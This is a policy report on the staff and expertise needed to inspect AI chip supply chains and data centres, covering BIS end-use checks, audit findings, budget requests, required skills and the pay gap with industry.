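# Staffing and expertise for inspecting AI computing and chip supply chains

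## What do inspectors of AI chips and data centres check?

AI chips are processors built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. The computing power they supply is called compute. Governments that want to influence how AI develops have mostly focused on chips because, as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a chip is a physical object and so easier to control than the other two ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. The United States has tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips in steps since October 2022, largely to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they would need for leading AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices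 exports of civilian goods with military uses, is in charge of these limits. Some researchers have gone further and outlined treaties under which states would limit large AI projects and allow inspections.

Rules on AI chips and data centres need people to check compliance, because a rule that nobody can check works only on those who would have complied anyway. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "relying on goodwill". Developers may not have that goodwill. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition pushes even well-meaning developers to neglect national security risks, and that malicious ones have little reason to care about a rule without enforcement. States face a problem similar to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides might prefer mutual restraint but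 neither will hold back without some way of seeing what the other is doing. Inspectors have to read the shipping papers, compare serial numbers with a list, and investigate any mismatches. If an agency has too few people to do this, what happens in practice will differ from what even a well-drafted rule requires.

### The path of one chip

Nvidia designs its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that production had started at TSMC's plants in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC prints many copies of the design onto a round slice of silicon called a wafer, which few factories in the world can do. An inspector at this stage would want to know how many wafers the plant processed, of which design, and for which customer. The customer already matters under US law. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains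 that, under a BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026, a factory needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless their designer counts as "approved" or "authorized".

A packaging company then cuts up the wafer, mounts the working chips with the connections that a server needs, and tests them. Nvidia's partners for this in Arizona are Amkor and SPIL. An inspector could check that the number of chips that came in equals the number of packaged chips that went out plus the number of rejects. The rejects need a separate check, because the count balances even if a chip recorded as scrap was never destroyed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires both factories and packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is of the controlled, data-centre kind unless they have permitted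 grounds for treating it otherwise.

A data centre can't use a packaged chip until a manufacturer builds it into a server. Nvidia planned plants in Texas for this work, with Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Dallas. Other server builders include Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. Nvidia's annual report of February 2026 describes its data-centre products as rack-scale systems, subsystems or modules, so from this point the chip travels inside larger equipment. The inspector needs a record that links the chip's serial number to a particular server, and the server to a rack and a buyer.

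Then the sale, where the path branches. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe three routes: a data centre may buy from Nvidia itself, from a server builder, or through a distributor and a reseller. There are only a few big distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics are the main ones), but the resellers are numerous, small and scattered around the world. Most of what an inspector can check along this stretch is paper:

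- the export licence, invoice, purchase order and the buyer's statement of what the chips are for, which should agree on the parties, quantities and destination;
- the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving report, which should match the licence;
- the buyer's ownership, and whether the buyer or its parent appears on a US list of restricted parties.

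Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. A foreign reseller remains liable under US law, but tracing the chips through its records may be impractical without its government's help.

In the data centre inspection that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the operator first hands over its inventory, a map of the racks and its receiving logs. The inspector then picks a random sample of chips, reads their serial numbers and compares them with the inventory. This requires an accurate inventory, and BIS's own records may not provide one, because they list what exporters have shipped over the years, which may differ from what is in a given building today.

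Reading the serial numbers may not be enough either. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for the real ones, which were already in China. One of the defendants allegedly attended the inspection posing as an assistant from the site's local law firm. So an inspector has to check that the machines run, that nobody has tampered with the labels, and that the people giving the tour are who they claim to be.

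Until recently, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the old guidance and calls the change a significant policy shift. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of chip speed, or about 750 H100s by a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that pool their computing over a network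 count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply to chips already in a foreign data centre if the operator later takes on different customers. Inspectors therefore have two more things to check after chips are delivered: who owns the data centre's customers, and how much compute each customer gets.

### Four different jobs

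The checks along this path belong to four jobs, which call for different access and, as later sections show, different people.

One is confirming how many chips were made. This happens at the factory and the packaging plant.

Inspectors also confirm where the chips are. They start from production or export records, and a person or device then establishes that a particular chip is in a particular place. BIS sends employees to see foreign buyers' servers mainly for this purpose.

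The third, workload verification, means checking what a set of chips has been computing. A chip can be at its licensed location and still be training a model that a treaty forbids. Scher and Thiergart describe one approach, "compute accounting", which compares the chip-hours a site could supply with the chip-hours used by verified jobs. In an invented example, a site has 10,000 chips, which could supply 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors have verified jobs that used 86 million, the remaining 1.6 million are unaccounted for, which is about a week's work for the whole site. Whether that is too much depends on the rule's limit. Verifying the jobs is the hard part, and a later section covers it.

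The last job is finding undeclared sites, which are data centres or factories whose owners have not reported them to the inspecting body. The chips might be in one hidden building or spread over many small premises. The first two jobs help a good deal with this one. Suppose factories made 1,000,000 chips, owners have proved that they scrapped 10,000, and inspectors have located 970,000 (these figures are also invented). Undeclared sites can then hold at most 20,000 chips, provided the factory count is right. Scher and Thiergart prefer this accounting to a direct search for secret data centres. They argue that hidden sites may be hard to spot and that developers are getting better at training one model across many locations, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch.

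Baker and colleagues use slightly different categories. They separate checking the uses an operator has declared from checking that it left none out, and they treat unreported work at a known data centre as a different problem from a hidden data centre. In this report, both kinds of check at a known site count as workload verification.

### Who does which job

Three kinds of agency could do this work. An export control bureau already exists, a domestic AI regulator exists in part, and an international inspectorate has only been proposed.

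| Job | Export control bureau | Domestic AI regulator | International inspectorate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count the chips made | In part, through factories' reports on some customers | Only if the factories are on its territory | Yes, under the proposals |
| Locate the chips | Yes, for exported chips | Within its borders | Yes |
| Check what they compute | Since November 2026, mainly for whom and how much | Within its borders, if the law says so | Yes |
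| Find undeclared sites | Indirectly, by investigating smuggling | Within its borders | Yes |

BIS is the working example of an export control bureau. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, BIS reviews licence applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, keeps lists of restricted buyers, investigates suspected violations, and carries out end-use checks. An end-use check is a visit to a foreign buyer, before or after shipment, to confirm that the buyer is genuine and that the goods are where they should be. Export control officers, who are BIS employees posted abroad, make many of these visits. These duties centre on goods that cross a border. A chip sent from Phoenix to a data centre in Texas is not an export, and BIS has no general duty to find out how it is used there.

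The November 2026 rule requires BIS to do some of the third job. The rule mostly concerns whose work the chips are doing, which an inspector can try to establish from customer files. But it exempts compute that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users. To confirm that exemption, an inspector needs some knowledge of what the chips are running, which a customer's ownership papers don't provide.

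Malaysia illustrates how a domestic regulator may see only part of what happens in data centres. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported on 12 November that the government plans to make data centres disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says the GPU requirement would cover only those under US export controls. Malaysia already has a strategic trade law from 2010 and, since July 2026, extra requirements for sending on AI chips of US origin, but it lacks information about how the chips are used. The trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers based in China, and an analyst told the newspaper that some operators may not know much themselves,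 because they provide the building and the infrastructure while somebody else controls the computing. The digital ministry expects to bring a data centre bill to parliament in 2027.

The international inspectorate would have the widest remit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry to which every maker of high-performance AI chips would report its production volumes and sales, with regular and surprise audits. Scher and Thiergart imagine international inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. BIS worries chiefly about smugglers and front companies, some of them state-backed, whereas a treaty inspectorate would have to plan for a government that hides things on its own territory and controls the inspectors' access to it.

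### Four terms for measuring the work

Coverage is the share of shipments, sites or chips that inspectors check in a year. For instance, checks after shipment reach less than 1 percent of the items exported annually to China and Hong Kong, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, OIG (2026). Low coverage may be tolerable if the agency is good at targeting, or choosing which shipments, sites or firms to inspect.

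The unit of effort is the person-day, one day's work by one person. A three-day visit by two inspectors takes six person-days, plus the time for preparation, travel and the report.

A task's delegability is how far someone other than the agency can do it without making the result less reliable. Avellar and Grunewald name three candidates to do most of the checks described above: BIS, the exporting company, and an independent auditor accredited by BIS (no such accreditation exists yet). Delegability varies by task. An exporter can match its own invoices to its shipping records, but it is a poor judge of whether it broke the law.

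When the agency hands a task to someone else, it still has to check their work, and the effort this takes is the oversight cost. If auditors visit a hundred data centres and the agency repeats five of those visits to see whether the auditors were honest and accurate, the oversight cost includes the person-days spent on those five back-checks and the time agency staff spend accrediting the auditors and reading their reports.

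## How many people do this work now, and how much do they check?

Congress funded 585 positions at BIS in fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 52 of the 585 were vacant.

Most of the growth had little to do with exports. Of the 182 new positions, 104 went to an office that keeps foreign adversaries' equipment out of American supply chains and is now working on a rule on Chinese and Russian components in cars. The licensing division, Export Administration, went from 217 positions to 218. Export Enforcement, which investigates violations and visits foreign buyers, grew from 171 to 247. These people cover everything BIS controls, including firearms and aircraft parts as well as chips, and none of the figures is for AI hardware staff alone.

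Besides the export control officers abroad, Export Enforcement has special agents, who investigate suspected violations and have police powers. It also has export compliance specialists, who work at desks and choose which foreign buyers to visit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few agents for its caseload. Most of its field offices have about 10 to 12, according to a former senior agent quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). The average agent has 26 cases and another 19 leads, far above the load at comparable agencies, according to BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). A case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close. An agent with a steady load of 26 cases that each last four and a half years would close about six a year. With 220 working days a year, that leaves about 38 days for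 each case if the agent works alone and spends no time on leads.

BIS had just 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in 10 locations, three of which it had opened only in 2022. Two agents based in the United States travelled to countries that no officer covered. These figures come from a BIS letter printed with the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), an audit covering fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

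### The 2027 request

For fiscal 2026, BIS requested $303 million and 830 positions, including 226 new posts in enforcement. Congress gave it $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that enforcement now has 299 positions (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). That is 52 more than in 2024, less than a quarter of the 226 it requested.

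For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the request is $450 million and 1,077 positions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026) lists what is in it:

- 290 more enforcement agents;
- 40 more export control officers abroad;
- 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases;
- 38 specialised engineers, who would judge whether goods need a licence and testify in criminal cases;
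- 40 people for tariff investigations, which BIS also runs.

The 1,077 positions in the BIS request for FY 2027 must be the bureau's total, although some accounts, such as Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, describe them as additions. Kessler testified that enforcement would grow from 299 positions to 669, an increase of 370. The 38 engineers and 40 tariff staff bring the number of new positions to 448. If all 1,077 were new, nobody has described the other 629. If 1,077 is the total, the bureau now has roughly 629 positions, which is close to the 637 reached by adding the 52 that enforcement has gained since 2024 to that year's 585.

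The items on the list also seem to overlap. The agents, officers and analysts add up to 387, 17 more than Kessler's 370. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) puts the agents and officers under a single item of $151.9 million, and Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) describes nearly the same sum as paying for 290 agents and 23 support specialists. Adding the 57 analysts to those 313 people gives exactly 370, so the 40 officers are probably among the 290 agents, and about 250 of the new agents would work in the United States. The $151.9 million comes to about $485,000 for each of the 313 people.

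| | 2013 | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positions, all of BIS | 403 | 585 | about 629 (worked out above) | 1,077 |
| Positions in enforcement | 171 | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Budget, all of BIS | about $94 million | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |

Congress may come close to the request this time. On 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its 2027 spending bill that covers the Commerce Department. The bill's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million for BIS, which is 8 percent below the request. The bill is not yet law. Even the full request would only slightly more than double the enforcement unit, well short of what Kessler says he needs. He told the House committee that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", and two orders of magnitude would be about 30,000 people.

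### Checks per officer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from 1,033 in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence. The other 1,786 were visits to buyers who already had the goods, or were supposed to. A bad result at that stage can lead to an investigation and make it harder for the buyer to get more, but the first shipment may already be gone.

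Export control officers did about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,620. The average per officer depends on the headcount, which BIS reports in different ways. The letter to the inspector general gives a headcount of twelve, including the analyst, which works out to about 135 checks each for the year, or 147 without the analyst. Kessler and Sheppard Mullin both put the current number abroad at 25, which would make the average about 65.

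Twelve is probably the more accurate figure for fiscal 2025. In its 2026 budget papers, from June 2025, BIS was still asking for money to more than double the number of its officers abroad, and the inspector general wrote in May 2026 that Congress had "recently" provided funds to hire more. The figure of 25 may also include posts that BIS has money for but hasn't filled.

Assuming 220 working days a year, an officer who does 135 checks has 1.6 days for each. At 65 checks, it would be 3.4 days. That time has to cover arranging the visit, travelling, inspecting the goods and writing the report, as well as other duties such as working with the host government. Either amount of time might be enough to find out whether a company exists and has a particular machine on its floor, but 1.6 days seems too short to sample serial numbers across a large data centre and confirm that the servers run.

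The 2027 request would bring the number abroad to 65. If each of them did 135 checks a year, the total would be almost 8,800, and at 65 checks each it would be about 4,200. Both totals are illustrations and assume that the desk staff could keep up, which the inspector general's audits give reason to doubt.

### The five steps of an end-use check

Suppose an American company has shipped servers to a buyer in Southeast Asia. (The example is invented, but the procedure is the one that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General pieced together from interviews with BIS specialists.)

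The first step is targeting. A specialist searches shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for shipments that look risky, and submits them to a supervisor for approval. The specialist then tries to get the licence and shipping papers from the exporter, and pictures of the product if possible, so the officer knows what to look for. Collecting these papers isn't mandatory.

The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the buyer or both, and the export control officer arranges a date through the US embassy and the host government. So the buyer will often know that someone is coming, and a dishonest one can use the time to borrow or fake the missing goods, much as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

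The officer then visits the site to check that the servers are there and that the buyer is using them as the licence allows. The officer collects evidence such as photographs, writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying in full. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, for instance that the servers have gone to someone else. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or there was no office at the address on the form.

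The fourth step is documentation. The specialist has five days to enter the result in BIS's case management system. A supervisor decides the final rating and closes the check.

In the last step, which the inspector general calls reporting, the specialist acts on an unfavorable or unverified rating. In both cases, the buyer goes on an internal watch list so that BIS will look more closely at any future licence application that names it. An unfavorable rating also requires an investigative lead, a preliminary inquiry that may become a case for the agents. If the rating is unverified, the specialist may nominate the buyer for the Unverified List, which restricts trade with foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm.

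The officer abroad is needed for only two of the five steps. A specialist works on four of them, and a supervisor must approve the check at the start and close it at the end.

### What went wrong at the desks

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published two audits of this process in 2026. The May audit covers checks meant to stop goods from reaching Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The June audit, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*, covers checks after shipment to China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024. Neither is about AI chips in particular, but the same staff handle chips under the same procedure.

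The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who selected the checks in the May audit and found that they worked mostly by hand, using filters and spreadsheets to search millions of shipping records. A senior BIS official compared the job to finding a needle in a haystack. The case management system couldn't combine data from different sources or suggest candidates for checks. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to query certain export databases, so they worked from spreadsheets that more experienced colleagues had pulled for them.

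Reading every export record would be impractical. There were 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024. At one minute per record and eight hours a day, reading them all once would take about 3,700 person-days, or 17 people working for a year. This rough calculation is only an illustration, and it leaves out exports to the rest of the world.

The specialists therefore had to rely on their own judgement about where to look. One searched shipments from the last 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. BIS has a document setting out its targeting priorities, but most of the specialists didn't say whether they used it, and one wasn't familiar with it. None of them carried out a risk assessment or recorded how they had chosen. As a result, no one can tell afterwards whether BIS checked the riskiest shipments, which matters because it checks so few.

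The June audit found failures in the later steps. Of the 642 checks that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong over the five years, 99 were still open in the system, and for 23 of those nobody had made the visit. The goods in those 23 shipments were worth $1.75 million in total. That is far less than the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro indictment, though an item's price is a poor guide to its military use. The auditors don't blame a shortage of officers. They recommend, among other things, that supervisors verify that specialists tell officers which checks to do, which suggests that at least some of the 23 visits were missed because the officers were never told about them.

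In most of the remaining 76 cases, officers had made the visit, but the specialist hadn't rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS's deadline for that is 10 days for a favorable result and five for an unfavorable one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for two years or more. As a result, in 13 cases BIS didn't put a Chinese party with an unfavorable result on the watch list until the auditors asked, and in five cases it opened no investigative lead.

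In the Russia audit, the auditors could see exactly how long the follow-up took. BIS told them that a party should go on the watch list within days. Here is what happened after the 94 checks that ended as unverified:

| Added to the watch list | Number of checks |
| --- | --- |
| On time | 26 |
| After 60 to 180 days | 20 |
| After 180 to 365 days | 10 |
| After more than a year | 23 |
| Not at all | 15 |

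The slowest took 706 days, during which the company could have been named in new licence applications without triggering the extra screening. BIS attributed the delays to the heavy workload when the United States was tightening its sanctions on Russia. Specialists had also failed to open an investigative lead after seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. In one case, a company supposedly based in Hong Kong had ignored the request for a visit and had no premises there. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

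Records were also incomplete. The auditors examined 157 of the Russia-related checks and found that 111 lacked shipping papers or other evidence in the system. The specialists could produce documents for 79 of them on request, but they found nothing for seven, not even the officer's trip report. The 157 aren't a random sample, because they include every check with a bad result and only 25 with a good one. The share might therefore be different for checks in general, though evidence is most likely to matter when the result is bad.

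Supervisors might have caught much of this. They told the auditors that they reviewed entries for accuracy, but didn't mention whether the checks followed BIS's priorities. The system can't alert anyone to an overdue check, so a supervisor has to open the records one at a time to find one. BIS management learned about the 99 open checks from the auditors. An inspector general audit published in 2020 had already found inconsistent targeting and checks left open for years. BIS agreed then to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced mostly explained how to enter data.

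BIS seems to have too few officers as well as too few specialists. It has only twelve officers for 73 countries, and it told the auditors that the number of officers and the travel budget limit how many checks it can do. But a visit is of little use if the result sits in a queue for a year, and hiring officers without adding specialists and improving supervision would lengthen the queue. The 2027 request would add 40 officers abroad and 57 analysts in the office where the specialists work. The budget figures don't show how many of the 57 would handle end-use checks rather than develop leads from other sources.

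### What BIS says in its defence

BIS accepted most of the recommendations, but it disputes the picture in three ways.

The auditors put coverage at "less than 1 percent" of exports. For China and Hong Kong it was far below that, at 642 checks on 9.35 million exports, or about one in 14,600. BIS replies that comparing its checks with all exports is unfair, because most American exports fall outside its authority and many of the rest, such as farm products, pose no security risk. This seems right. A count of exports also gives a box of spare parts the same weight as a shipment of AI servers.

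A better denominator would be the exports that BIS considers risky, but neither BIS nor the auditors give that number. Licence applications are a crude substitute. BIS processed about 30,500 of them in 2025, from all countries and for all products. If each of the year's 1,786 post-shipment checks had concerned a different licensed sale, they would have covered about 6 percent. The true share is lower, because BIS also checks goods that don't need a licence and one licence can cover several shipments. The inspector general also asked BIS to work out how many checks would be enough, but BIS refused.

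BIS also takes the results as a sign that the checks work, because almost 20 percent of those related to Russia and Belarus (132 of 676) had a bad result. But 94 of the 132 were unverified, meaning that the officer couldn't establish what had happened. Officers found signs of a violation in the other 38, or 6 percent of the 676. Those findings are still useful, and so is learning that a company can't be found at its own address. We can't infer much from the rate of bad results about how much diversion the checks miss, because the specialists picked these shipments for looking suspicious. A high rate could mean that they chose well, or that diversion was so common that almost any method would have found some.

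The third argument is about penalties, which rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. BIS describes this as an 18-fold increase. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines every year, according to Sheppard Mullin.

The totals depend on a few very large cases, though. A single $95 million penalty against the chip design software company Cadence made up most of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. In the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, BIS imposed more than $258 million, of which $252 million came from Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. Indictments rose less sharply, from 112 to 162, or 45 percent. Lutnick's ratio is unstable for the same reason as the totals. Penalties in 2025 were almost four times the enforcement division's 2024 budget of $86 million, while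 those in 2024 were about a fifth of it. And if cases take four to five years, many of the 2025 penalties came from investigations that began around 2020 or 2021, so they are weak evidence of whether BIS has enough people now.

### The licensing desks

Licensing officers set the terms that end-use checks test a buyer against after shipment, but they don't inspect anything themselves. Their division processed 24,782 applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023 with almost the same number of positions, so applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174. These averages cover the whole division, which also does other work, including tariff investigations.

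In 2025 the number fell to about 30,500. Applications took an average of 62 days, compared with 60 the year before, even with a 43-day government shutdown, according to BIS's annual report. The statutory benchmark is 90 days. BIS says it has stopped "rubber-stamping" applications, and closer reading takes more time per case.

Sheppard Mullin, a law firm that represents exporters, describes a worse situation, with an existing backlog, holds that BIS reportedly placed on licences in 2025, and reported instructions to licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. Both accounts can be true, because the 62-day average covers only applications that BIS has processed and leaves out those still on hold.

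The 2027 budget request offers little help with licensing. Kessler describes even the 38 engineers in it as support for enforcement. Sheppard Mullin found nothing in the request about the licensing backlog, and advises exporters not to expect faster approvals even if BIS gets all the money it asked for.

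## What skills are needed, and can governments hire people who have them?

Most of the new staff in the 2027 budget request of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would be investigators and analysts, whom the bureau has recruited for decades. It will probably have more trouble finding the 38 engineers in the request. The four inspection jobs are counting the chips made, locating them, checking what they compute, and finding undeclared sites. Each similarly requires some skills that any government with a customs service and a police force already has on staff, and others that are found mainly at the companies the inspectors would be checking.

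The table lists eleven skills and the jobs that need them. The training times are rough estimates of how long a graduate in a related subject would take to learn to work without close supervision. The ratings of how common each skill is in government are also judgements, although budget requests and job advertisements support the ratings for several of the scarce skills.

| Skill | Jobs that need it | In government | Time to train |
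| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customs and shipping data analysis | Locating chips, finding undeclared sites | Common | 6 to 12 months |
| Criminal investigation | Locating chips, finding undeclared sites | Common | 1 to 2 years |
| Law | All four | Common | 4 to 5 years, including law school |
| Forensic accounting | Counting chips, locating chips, finding undeclared sites | Fairly common | 2 to 3 years |
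| Languages | All four, for work abroad | Fairly common, but rarely in people with technical skills | About 2 years full time for Mandarin, less than 1 for Malay |
| Server and network hardware | Locating chips, workload verification | Fairly common | 6 to 18 months |
| Power and cooling | Workload verification, finding undeclared sites | Fairly common, mostly in energy agencies | 1 to 2 years |
| Semiconductor process engineering | Counting chips | Scarce | 5 years or more, mostly inside a factory |
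| Machine learning engineering | Workload verification | Scarce | 2 to 4 years |
| Firmware and chip security | Locating chips, workload verification | Scarce | 4 to 6 years |
| Cryptography | Locating chips by device, workload verification | Scarce outside intelligence agencies | 5 to 7 years, usually with a doctorate |

A new analyst can learn to work with shipping records fairly quickly, and better software needn't make the job much harder to learn. In 2022 Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said that learning modern data tools was "not PhD learning curve stuff", according to Focus Technica's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say*. He was speaking at the launch of a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, whose researchers estimated that such tools could make analysts 5 to 10 times as productive. They put the cost at around $45 million a year, including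 the extra staff needed to adopt the tools. The productivity forecast may well be too high, since it comes from people who wanted BIS to buy the software. But even doubling productivity would help specialists who search millions of records with spreadsheets.

The scarce skills are harder to replace with software or a short course. One is process engineering, the work of running a chip factory. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers with room for 60 chips on each (these figures are invented). If 80 percent of the chips work, it should produce 48,000 good ones. If the factory reports that only 70 percent worked, the total is 42,000. The paperwork balances whether or not the other 6,000 really failed, so the inspector has to judge whether 70 percent is plausible for that design at that stage of production. Someone who has worked in a similar factory might know, but a customs officer almost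 certainly wouldn't.

Firmware is the software built into a chip or server that starts it up and reports its identity. Anyone who can alter it may be able to make a chip report a false serial number, so inspectors who read serial numbers off a screen need a specialist to have checked the firmware. Cryptographers design and test ways for an operator to prove that a log of past computing is unaltered without showing everything in it. Power engineers can do a cruder check by comparing a data centre's power use with the chips it declares. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a data centre that declares 2,000 of them but uses 15 megawatts is also running other equipment.

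To verify a workload, a machine learning engineer would read the records of a computing job and judge whether they match the operator's description of it. There is no standard procedure for this. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Position* that no method then existed for verifying whether someone was training a large model. Research has moved on since, but an agency hiring for this work still needs some people who can develop new methods, as well as people who can follow a procedure.

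### What agencies advertise for

BIS wants the 38 new engineers for casework. To convict a reseller of exporting a chip without a licence, prosecutors have to prove that the chip needed one, which may depend on whether its processing performance was above the legal limit. An engineer works this out from the specifications and may then have to defend the answer in court against the defendant's own expert. Kessler didn't mention sending the new engineers to data centres, so the officers who go there would still need technical training or a specialist to travel with them. Kessler put the cost of the 38 engineers at $11.7 million, or about $308,000 each. The year before, BIS had asked for 19 specialised engineers and $6 million, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

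A bill in Congress would let BIS hire up to 25 more experts from outside the civil service. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) says the House version is meant for people such as semiconductor engineers, AI researchers and cybersecurity analysts, which is close to the table's list of scarce skills. The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026), names no professions. It would let BIS study each year which skills it could not find through normal hiring, and then recruit for those.

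The closest thing to a job advertisement for workload verification is *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This Commerce Department unit tests AI models and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The job involves testing American and foreign AI systems, running machine learning experiments, building the software for the tests and briefing officials. The junior grade requires a year of specialised experience in AI research or in building software systems. For the senior grade, that year must include designing research methods and leading technical teams. Applicants can't use a degree to qualify. Because of what it calls a "severe shortage of candidates", the center is hiring under a direct-hire authority, which lets it skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants.

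An engineer with this background could probably learn to check a data centre's records of its training runs. But CAISSI mostly tests models that companies have agreed to share, whereas an inspector has to consider that the operator may have falsified the records.

### How many technical staff AI regulators have

In the European Union, a unit of the European Commission's AI Office called A3 supervises the most powerful AI models. When it gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, it had 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), or 37 according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes an "additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. This is probably the same team, but it could also mean that the office was adding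 38 people. The unit can demand access to models, order safety measures, and fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. The companies it supervises include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

A3 struggled to hire, and it had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience. He had worked on telecoms policy and had no direct experience in AI safety, tportal reports. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). For now the Commission also draws on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, appointed for two years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act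 enforcement*. The panel is larger than the unit it helps, but its members only advise and don't run investigations.

The US center, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The think tank IFP estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computing. IFP puts CAISI's actual funding at about $15 million, because it also has a loan from a federal technology fund. That total would pay for 43 people, while the British institute's budget would pay for around 230 at the same cost per employee. These figures only illustrate scale, since salaries and computing budgets differ between the two countries.

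The US center's leadership has been unstable this year. In April its director lost the job within days of starting. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been filling in since then. In October the White House was planning to take three of the center's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. That would be a large loss for an organisation of perhaps 30 or 40 people.

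None of these bodies inspects chips or data centres as its main work. They are the obvious places to borrow staff who understand AI workloads, but they have too few of them.

### The pay gap

Some of the figures below show a person's pay, and others show the employer's total cost, which also includes benefits, office space and other overheads.

| Person | Amount per year | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
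| Nuclear or chemical weapons inspector | $80,000 to $130,000 | Pay |
| US official at the top of the ordinary scale, Washington, 2025 | $195,200 | Pay |
| US official at the top of any federal scale | About $250,000 | Pay |
| Senior engineer at a leading AI company | $500,000 to $3 million | Pay |
| BIS engineer in the 2027 request | About $308,000 | Cost |
| CAISSI technical employee | About $350,000 | Cost |
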